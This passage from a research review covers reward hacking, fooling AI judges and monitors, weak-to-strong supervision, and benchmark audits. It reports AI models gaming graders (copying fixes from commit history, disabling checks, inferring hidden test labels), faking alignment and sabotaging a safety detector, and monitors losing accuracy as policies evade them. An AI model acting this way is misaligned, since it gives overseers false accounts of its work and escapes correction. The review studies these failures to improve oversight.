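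Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six, and the policy had produced it most often in only two. In those runs, no pattern that started with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, so the pattern in the example, with an exposure of 1.5, would probably not have taken hold within the 300 training steps.

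But the researchers had planted these patterns before the main training, by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers with about a quarter of them replaced by the 14 patterns. Without this, the policy would hardly ever have produced them, since only 19 of its 174,760 original responses contained any, or less than 0.03 per step. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which available exploit wins, but not about how often exploits arise naturally. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3–3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which one won in every run.

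All the exploitation happened on hard problems. This training method divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so in a group of eight where a share q of the answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

This is about 1.9 if 20% pass and about 0.7 if 65% pass, so the same exploit affects training much more when most honest attempts fail. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

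Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a chosen pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally dominated, a different one took over, and exploitation was delayed by only 10 to 20 steps. In some runs without such a rule, a second pattern replaced the first late in training. Exposure can't predict these later changes, because the policy has changed by then. Once nearly every response uses the same exploit, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it.

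High accuracy on ordinary answers also did not mean that a judge was harder to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's normal answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. Wang's finding that better judges were harder to exploit may depend on the kind of exploit, because the policies in that study relied on ordinary wrong answers, and AUC directly measures how well a judge detects those.

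Developers can calculate exposure only for patterns they already know about. If a reviewer sees nothing wrong with an exploit, w is about as high as it is for honest work, and exposure depends mainly on how often the policy tries the exploit.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to check the work carefully may not stop it from accepting wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used the same model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge on GSM8K. The policy had to answer with very little reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Zhou then trained it on pairs of its own answers to prefer the ones the judge had accepted over the ones the judge had rejected. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

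Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge passes, and w its wrong-acceptance rate. The pass rate P is

P = a·t + (1 − a)·w

Subtracting the accuracy gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

P − a = (1 − a)·w − a·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − a

When a policy is right 20% of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and after training the judge overstated it by about 74. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at about 84%, and after training the judge overstated it by about nine points.

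Other companies' models also missed many of the errors. Before training, a Llama judge accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers and a Gemma judge accepted 76%. Afterwards, they accepted 57% and 92%, although the policy had never trained against them. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. When Zhou used this panel as the reward, the panel ended up accepting 73% of wrong answers, and a larger Qwen judge outside it also became easier to fool. This is the shared blind spot from the theory of multiple reviewers, enlarged by training. It isn't universal, since Wang found less transfer between judges, and exploits of the smallest Qwen judge hardly worked on a Llama judge.

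Zhou next told the Qwen judge to recompute the answer and to reject the candidate if unsure, but it still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou made the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, which remained visible, it passed only 1.2%. This test used only 128 problems, but a Llama judge that also had to answer first passed only 3.5%.

The judge could solve about 93% of these problems on its own. If it had answered independently, it would have accepted a wrong candidate only when it made the same mistake itself, so its wrong-acceptance rate could not have exceeded its own error rate of about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the instruction to recompute had not made the judge independent. It had presumably followed the solution in front of it and agreed with each step. The result also weakens the idea that a judge is safe if it is much better than the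 policy at solving the problems, because this one failed despite a solve rate of 93% against the policy's 20%.

Zhou tested a stricter version as a training reward. The judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate answer, which passed only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs, this accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented the exploitation but did not teach the policy more mathematics, since accuracy stayed flat.

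Having a judge solve the problem itself before grading helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose from 16 candidate programs and compared how often the chosen programs passed the judge with how often they passed the real tests. An 8B judge's pass rate was 38 points higher than the real one, and solving the problem first reduced that gap to 23 points. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, solving first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points.

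It also helps only when the exploit leads to a wrong answer, so it would not catch a correct bug fix copied from a project's later history.

### Monitors that catch most exploits

Developers often base the reward on tests and use a judge only to cancel it when the judge finds cheating, as Xiaomi does. Researchers tested this arrangement by training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model did this in 0.09% of attempts. When trained without a monitor, it discovered the exploit within about 100 steps, and after training it used the exploit on about 79% of new problems.

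The researchers tried two responses to a flag. *Screening* removes the flagged attempt from the update, while a *penalty* lowers its reward. With a perfect monitor, both kept exploitation below 1%. They then added random errors to the monitor's verdicts to see how accurate it needed to be.

With penalties and a 90% accurate monitor, one run still ended in heavy exploitation, because cheating continued to pay. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. A caught exploit lost the 3, so it earned 0.5, and a missed one earned 3.5. On average, an exploit was worth

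0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that failed the tests earned 0.5, so on problems the policy couldn't solve, cheating earned more on average even though the monitor caught nine exploits out of ten. Even random misses can therefore make cheating in general worthwhile. A penalty of 4 instead of 3 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1 (0.9 × −0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5), but a larger penalty also does more damage when the monitor flags honest work.

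A monitor's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether it would work. A *probe*, which looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it kept exploitation at about zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, was only about 50% accurate, but it caught roughly 85–95% of exploits, and penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection. Its many false alarms made the policy learn less about programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

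In the runs that ended in exploitation, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to finish. In one, the policy's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The policy may have been learning to avoid detection, but with so few runs the drop in accuracy could also be a coincidence. Every monitor had also been set up to find this exploit, so the results overstate how well monitors would detect exploits that nobody has recognised.

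### What policies learn from rewarded exploits

Exploits that the reviewer misses may affect a policy's behavior beyond the task it was rewarded for. In 2025, Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also developed behaviors it had not been trained for. It began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

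Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks. A reviewer who read only its chats could have missed the problem.

Anthropic also varied what it told the model about reward hacking during training. Instructions that explicitly allowed it, known as *inoculation prompts*, greatly reduced the other bad behaviour, while strict warnings against it made that behaviour more common. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats despite a ban learns to see itself as a rule-breaker more generally, whereas a model that has permission does not. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses inoculation when training Claude, in case reward hacks go undetected. The method suits cases where reviewers fail to recognize an exploit, because the developer doesn't have to identify it, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning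 the exploit.

The hints make this weaker evidence about ordinary training, where a policy has to find exploits on its own. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested the finding outside Anthropic with publicly available code and models. Misalignment rates were low and the error bars fairly wide, so it is hard to conclude much from their inoculation experiments.

In Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model called Hacker-Opus. They report that the model they started from, which had not yet learned to reward hack, never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They therefore consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind real incidents in which Anthropic's models made such attacks. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't establish that reward hacking caused the misalignment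 in those models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

Neither Anthropic study distinguished exploits that a reviewer examined and passed from those that nobody read. The policy's update depends on the reward, so why an exploit was missed should not affect what the policy learns. Qi and colleagues recommend testing environments for exploits and monitoring transcripts, but they expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter, and want methods such as inoculation for the exploits that testing and monitoring miss.

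Later checks can miss the consequences too. In its assessment of the cyberattack incidents, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. It has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

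## Experiments on training a stronger model with a weaker model's labels

A policy that trains against a live judge can search for that judge's mistakes. Developers also train models on labels they collected beforehand, for example to build a reward model or a detector of reward hacking. The mistakes in those labels are fixed, so the model can only reproduce them or learn to answer correctly despite them.

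Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) started research on weak-to-strong supervision at OpenAI with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of a human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the *student*, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

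PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is usually the accuracy on test questions with known answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as if its labels had all been correct.

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% of test photos right. A newer vision model got 64.2% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%. A weaker student got only 60.7% right with AlexNet's labels but had a higher PGR, 57.8%, because its ceiling was just 63.7%. PGR compares each student with its own ceiling, so it can't be used to rank students by accuracy.

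### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues measured the capability gap by pretraining compute, and the student had up to several million times as much as the supervisor.

On 22 language tasks converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when it was small. They recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, and for a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share.

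The worst results came from reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three to reviewing training data. The "correct" labels were people's preferences, so a student that missed a flaw in a response would have counted as right if the people had missed it too.

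Burns and colleagues could improve on plain fine-tuning, though no method worked everywhere. In chess it helped to go through models of intermediate size, each labelling data for the next. For reward modelling, extra training on the text of the responses, without the preferences, raised PGR by 10–20 points. The biggest improvement was on the language tasks and came from an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which gives weight to the student's own opinion. In effect, the student trains towards the target

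target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict

where the verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's verdict is yes, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student moves towards yes although its supervisor leaned towards no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

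The method sets its threshold so that half the examples in each batch count as a yes, which works because the researchers had balanced the tasks between yes and no. A developer who wants to detect exploits doesn't know how common they are. The reviewers' labels would give an estimate, but it would be too low if the reviewers had missed a whole kind of exploit.

### Evidence that students copy mistakes

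Burns and colleagues found that, with plain fine-tuning, the student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students were copying some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions.

When the gap between the weak supervisor and the stronger student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points for reward modelling and 15 points for language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

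Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but it may depend on the mistakes being hard to predict. In another test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to each question, which made it trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

### Random and systematic mistakes

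Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each label the same 1,000 transcripts, 800 honest and 200 containing exploits. The policy edited the tests in 160 of the exploits and copied the fix from the project's later Git history in the other 40. Ana catches every edited test but mistakes the copying for housekeeping, so she passes all 40 copies. Ben understands both kinds of exploit but carelessly passes 40 of the 200 at random, or about 32 edited tests and 8 copies.

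Ben labeled 32 of the 40 copies as exploits. A model that learns how he usually labels such transcripts will therefore treat copying as an exploit, and will be right about the eight he missed. If a reviewer misses a share m of exploits at random, a share 1 − m of each kind still gets the right label, so the majority is right as long as m is below one half. Ana labeled all 40 copies as honest work. With ten times as much data, Ben would label about 320 of 400 copies correctly, and Ana would still label all 400 incorrectly.

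A student could still avoid repeating Ana's mistake. She labelled 160 other exploits correctly, and a capable model might use them to learn a general idea of cheating that also covers copying. Its judgments would then have to contradict 40 of its training labels. That is less likely if the exception is easy to learn, and "recovering an old commit is fine" is an easy rule for a model with knowledge of Git.

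Burns and colleagues used artificial labels to test how much the pattern of mistakes matters. In one experiment the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce every mistake, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers flipped labels at random to get the same accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. They also flipped the labels of the longest questions, and students learned this simple pattern much faster than the mistakes of a real small model.

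*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that trained on their own answers to problems with long numbers. The models coped with random corruption of up to 80% of the training data, but did worse with their own biased answers than with randomly corrupted ones of similar accuracy. (Random errors in long numbers scatter over many possible answers, so the right one can remain the most common even when most labels are wrong. A yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one way, so it can't tolerate nearly as many errors.)

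None of these experiments used labels from a reviewer who had missed one kind of reward hacking. The closest evidence comes from the *HackTrace* detectors that learned to treat failed attempts as a sign of honesty, but their labels followed a definition and were not mistakes.

### What an audit of labels can miss

Ana and Ben have the same overall error rate (4%), the same wrong-acceptance rate (20%) and no false alarms. An expert who rechecked 250 labels from each would find about ten mistakes in each sample, and a report that gave only the totals would show no difference between them.

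The expert could tell them apart by sorting the mistakes. All ten of Ana's would be copies. Copies make up a fifth of the exploits, so ten random misses would all be copies only about once in ten million times. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing systems, recommends such sorting because one repair can fix every error with the same cause. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias research results even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high.

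Sorting doesn't help if the auditor shares Ana's blind spot. The auditor would then find no mistakes in her labels. In Ben's full set, the auditor would count the 32 edited tests he missed as mistakes, along with his 32 correct flags on copies, which would look like false alarms. The auditor would put Ana's error rate at 0% and Ben's at 6.4%, and the developer would presumably keep Ana.

Shared causes can also matter in reinforcement learning. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer without changing the grader's error rate.

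Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. When a different wrong answer was rewarded on each problem, the share fell to 2.5% after training. When the same wrong answer was rewarded on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, though the runs varied widely. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where an answer earns no reward also makes that answer less likely on the one problem where it does. This effect disappeared when each problem had a separate copy of the model.

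Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a grader that removed the same number of accepted mistakes. Accuracy was higher after removing the mistake that all the problems shared than after removing scattered ones, by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 at a higher one. The model's reward was high after either repair, so a developer watching the training curve would not have noticed the difference. This experiment does concern exploits, since the model earned rewards for wrong answers, but the researchers had planted those answers beforehand and the model is very small.

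### When a student can do better than its supervisor

Goel and colleagues repeated the language experiments with open models, using four supervisors with 1–3 billion parameters and three students with 7–9 billion. They ask how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. They attribute the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model can answer questions that the other can't, so the similarity of their errors matters as well as their accuracy.

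Mathematical work often starts from the mistakes that a student is unable to copy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by linear methods and measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. In the simplest case, the student can represent certain patterns and discards everything else in the labels. Let E_in be the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent, E_out the rest, and A the error that the student would have with correct labels. Then

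supervisor's error = E_in + E_out
student's error = A + E_in

The student does better than the supervisor if E_out is greater than A. Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and A is 2. If the student can represent only 1 of the 5, its error is 1 + 2 = 3, but if it can represent 4, its error is 4 + 2 = 6. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students with very different errors.

This is a problem for Ana's labels, because a capable model can easily represent the difference between copying a commit and editing a test. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a related result, in which the student's guaranteed improvement depends on its *misfit*, the amount by which its predictions differ from the labels. A student that reproduces Ana's labels exactly has no misfit and therefore no guaranteed improvement.

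Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer of their teacher's mistakes, so an inability to copy mistakes cannot be the whole explanation for why students outperform their teachers. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows another way this can happen. The student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for features the teacher cannot capture. This explanation fits the language results better, and the mechanism would help with an exploit if pretraining had already given the student the right concept of cheating.

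*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that in simple models, under some conditions, the student beats its teacher only if the number of weak labels stays within certain bounds. Under others, extra labels help if the student is large enough.

Comparing several supervisors does not solve the problem either. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between supervisors cannot reveal an error they all share, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If every supervisor's estimate is too high by the same amount, their labels look the same as if the truth were higher and they had made no common error. Some correct labels are enough to tell these two cases apart, but someone has to be able to produce them. The number needed depends on what the supervisors leave unresolved.

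### Differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues give several reasons their results may be too optimistic. Their students had no particular practice at predicting what a smaller model would say, whereas future models that learn from human text may predict human judgements very well. Such a model could answer as a person would, like the human simulator in the diamond vault. People's mistakes may also differ from those of small models.

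The students' pretraining data probably included human work on many of the test tasks, which may have made the right answers easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in such data in the same way. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students were pretrained without image labels and still outperformed their supervisor.

The most important gap for reward hacking is that Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the resulting reward models, a test they leave to future work. A reward model can have a high PGR on ordinary responses and still reward an exploit that a policy would learn to produce. The supervisors were also trained on correct labels for the task, which would not exist for an unrecognised exploit.

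Later critics argue that average accuracy can hide where a student goes wrong. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) suggests that a student might behave badly only where its supervisor lacks knowledge. It proposes looking for questions that the student could handle but the supervisor could not, and checking whether a conflicting training goal makes the student do worse on them. The supervisor would not notice if the student got worse only on those questions.

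In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two collections of human preferences between chatbot responses, using four combinations of training methods. They call an error *blind-spot deception* if the student is confidently wrong while its supervisor is close to 50–50. Of the statistics they examined, the variance of the student's confidence was most strongly associated with these errors.

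"Deception" is a misleading name for this, because the measure requires only a confident mistake about which response people preferred. The measure also leaves out cases where the supervisor was confidently wrong. Ana had no doubts about the copied fixes, so a student that confidently adopted her view would not count as deceptive.

### Automated research at Anthropic

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. On a chat preference dataset, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000 according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

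The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so their score of 0.97 probably overstates how well their methods would do on new data. Their best idea also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second worked on mathematics and not on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough.

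These gains concern ordinary mistakes, and one of the methods might make Ana's kind of mistake worse. That method reached a PGR of 0.75 by training only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data. A label fits well if the student can predict it and similar examples have the same label. This filter would tend to remove Ben's scattered misses, because most similar transcripts have the opposite label. It could well keep Ana's 40 copies, since they all have the same label.

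The agents also exploited the evaluation. They noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and they worked out some of the hidden test labels from changes in their score. On programming tasks they ran the code to check whether it was correct, which bypassed both the supervisor and the student. The researchers had worked hard to make the tests resistant to such tricks but had predicted none of these. The agents found new ones after the environment was patched, so the researchers recommend checking any idea the agents discover on datasets not used in the search.

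## Evidence from audits of environments, labels and benchmarks in use

The experiments described so far had some kind of answer key. A developer with thousands of real environments has none, and usually learns of a reviewer's mistake only when someone reviews the same material again. The defects found in the second review give a lower bound on how many the first reviewer missed, because the second reviewer can miss defects too, and may well miss the same ones.

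Many missed defects are not recognition failures. Some were missed because reviewers never examined the faulty part. Others, such as tests that reject correct work, make a task unfair but are not exploits, which require a grader that accepts work it should reject. To tell these cases apart, it helps to know who had checked the material before, what they were looking for and what finally exposed the problem.

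Most of the detailed public audits concern benchmarks. Training data gets less outside scrutiny, although critic models have found errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Benchmark audits are still a useful guide to training environments, because developers build many coding benchmarks and training environments from old bug fixes.

### SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI suspected that many tasks in SWE-bench were unfair and recruited 93 developers with Python experience to screen them (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks by hand, and applicants had to pass a test based on those tasks. The developers did not need to know the software projects beforehand, but they had time to study them.

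Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Each rated from 0 to 3 how badly the description left out necessary information and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. This removed 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. Counting overlaps once and including tasks removed for other problems, the total was 68.3%. OpenAI picked the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the roughly 540 that remained.

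This was a strict check for unfairness, but exploits got much less attention. The developers did not rate whether a policy could game the tests, though they could mention it in a free-text box for other major problems. A developer could therefore answer both rating questions correctly and still let an exploitable task through.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a re-review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required particular implementation details. In 26, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

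In one of the 49, the task is to change a tool that diagrams Python code so that it reads the code's type annotations. The tests import a helper function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. All three developers who reviewed the task in 2024 must have rated its problems as minor or absent, because one severe rating would have removed it. Comparing the description with the first lines of the tests would have exposed the mismatch. If the developers made that comparison, they failed to recognise a visible defect, though not an exploit.

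A rough calculation suggests that misses like this were common. Suppose all of the roughly 1,160 tasks that the developers removed were defective. The three reviewers together then missed at least 82 of about 1,240 defective tasks, or 6.6%. If their misses were independent, each reviewer missed about 40% of the defects, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 6.4%. OpenAI thought the filter was probably overzealous, which would make the true miss rate higher. It is more likely that the misses were not independent, because some defects were hard for everyone to see, or that the engineers of 2026 applied a stricter standard.

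The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so defective tasks were more likely to be chosen. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be defective, so that is the lower bound. Epoch AI had earlier described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

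OpenAI's method of selecting tasks also made the audit poorly suited to finding exploits. If a task's tests accept bad work, a model will tend to pass the task every time, so OpenAI would not have picked it for the audit. The 82 tasks are therefore evidence of how often careful people miss defects, but almost no evidence of how often they miss exploits.

Unfair tests can still encourage exploits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter by name and correctly guessed that a later release of the software had added it. In a training environment, an attempt that used such inside knowledge would have received the large advantage given to the only attempt that succeeds.

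### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had tested the new benchmark for signs that models had memorised the answers, and found fewer than in Verified. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

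An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the software investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals exclude any broken tasks it missed.

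Many of these defects again make correct work fail. Tests with low coverage are the category closest to an exploit, because they let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents and the researcher chose it in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI reports that this was the largest difference between the two reviews. There is no answer key to show who was right, and the engineers were stricter in general. But if the engineers were right, the AI-led review overlooked more than half of the tasks where an incomplete fix could pass.

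The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks passes 587. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so such a model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required. A reviewer who sees only the pass rate can't tell these passes from good work.

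The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This exploit was well known by then. An audit of an earlier coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had found the same copying in 24.4% of the model's runs on SWE-bench Verified, according to a post by moogician, a developer who audits benchmarks. The model's score fell from 81.4% to 76.2% after correction. The drop is much smaller than the share of runs with copying, so the model could presumably have solved many of those tasks without copying.

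Removing the history does not always stop reward hacking. Poolside removed it after its own model had mined it for reference solutions, but a review of sample transcripts then found several deeper layers of reward hacks. Changes to the benchmark alone could not prevent the deepest of these.

### Patches that pass the tests

GSO is a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster. A patch must keep the program working correctly and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. Originally, tests did all of the reviewing, and they checked only results.

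Shetty and Jain (2025), who work on the benchmark, noticed more and more cheating over several months and built a detector. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a rubric that separates real improvements from gaming, then takes the majority verdict from several runs. On average, the detector classed 30% of a model's attempts as reward hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so those tests stopped only about two-fifths of the hacks. The speed requirement stopped many of the hacks that passed, so fewer than 18% of attempts earned a score by cheating.

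Models tuned their code to the test inputs, deleted features or stored the results of earlier calls for reuse. Storing results is also an ordinary way to speed up a program. Whether it is an exploit depends on whether real users would benefit, which a test that measures only speed cannot show. GPT-5 had the expert's patch for comparison, while the TRACE judges had no such reference when they missed exploits that depended on meaning.

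Shetty and Jain refined the detector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. This can reduce false alarms, but it cannot show how many hacks the detector missed. Asking the same model repeatedly does not reveal those hacks either if it makes the same mistake about an exploit each time.

### Old transcripts at NIST

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched for cheating in the transcripts of evaluations it had already run for other purposes. Automatic graders had scored the results, but there were too many transcripts for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three AI models review each transcript. Each model receives the original score, the intended solution and a rubric that includes examples of known kinds of cheating and a category for anything else. Each model rates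 its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

The highest rate of cheating was on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to attack a server through a specified security flaw. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of these transcripts. In CAISI's example, GPT-4o overwhelmed a server with random data. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it could not distinguish this from the intended attack. Several models cheated on the same few tasks.

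Cheating was much rarer on the other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models succeeded by using solutions from the internet in at least 0.3% of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in at least 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the tests in at least 0.2%. CAISI calls these figures lower bounds and warns that its system may still miss cases.

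Most of these exploits had gone unnoticed because nobody had searched for them, though the evidence was often plain to anyone who did. In one transcript, o3 wrote that it would download the fix from the project's website for "a lesson". In another, o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, and it disabled the check instead.

The reviewing models also had trouble with evidence they could see. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that they struggled to tell from a transcript whether the tested model had succeeded, and that they mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, particularly in hacking puzzles, where the answer can be hidden in many ways. Their reliability improved significantly once CAISI gave them the intended solutions. During development, CAISI also asked them to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected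 one. This produces many false alarms, but a reviewer can do it without understanding the exploit.

Some of the uncertainty came from CAISI's instructions. CAISI had not told models not to look up answers on Cybench. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any additional details of the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Clearer rules reduced the reviewers' false alarms. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule.

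The same page says that Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks. A drop like that would be a warning even if every reviewer had mistaken the searches for normal research.

### An agent that searches for exploits

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, built an AI agent that reads a benchmark's grading code, looks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks, and tests whether each one works. The agent confirmed 45 exploits in an audit of 13 widely used benchmarks, according to a post by moogician. The post says that human reviewers had missed them "not because they were subtle, but because nobody was looking".

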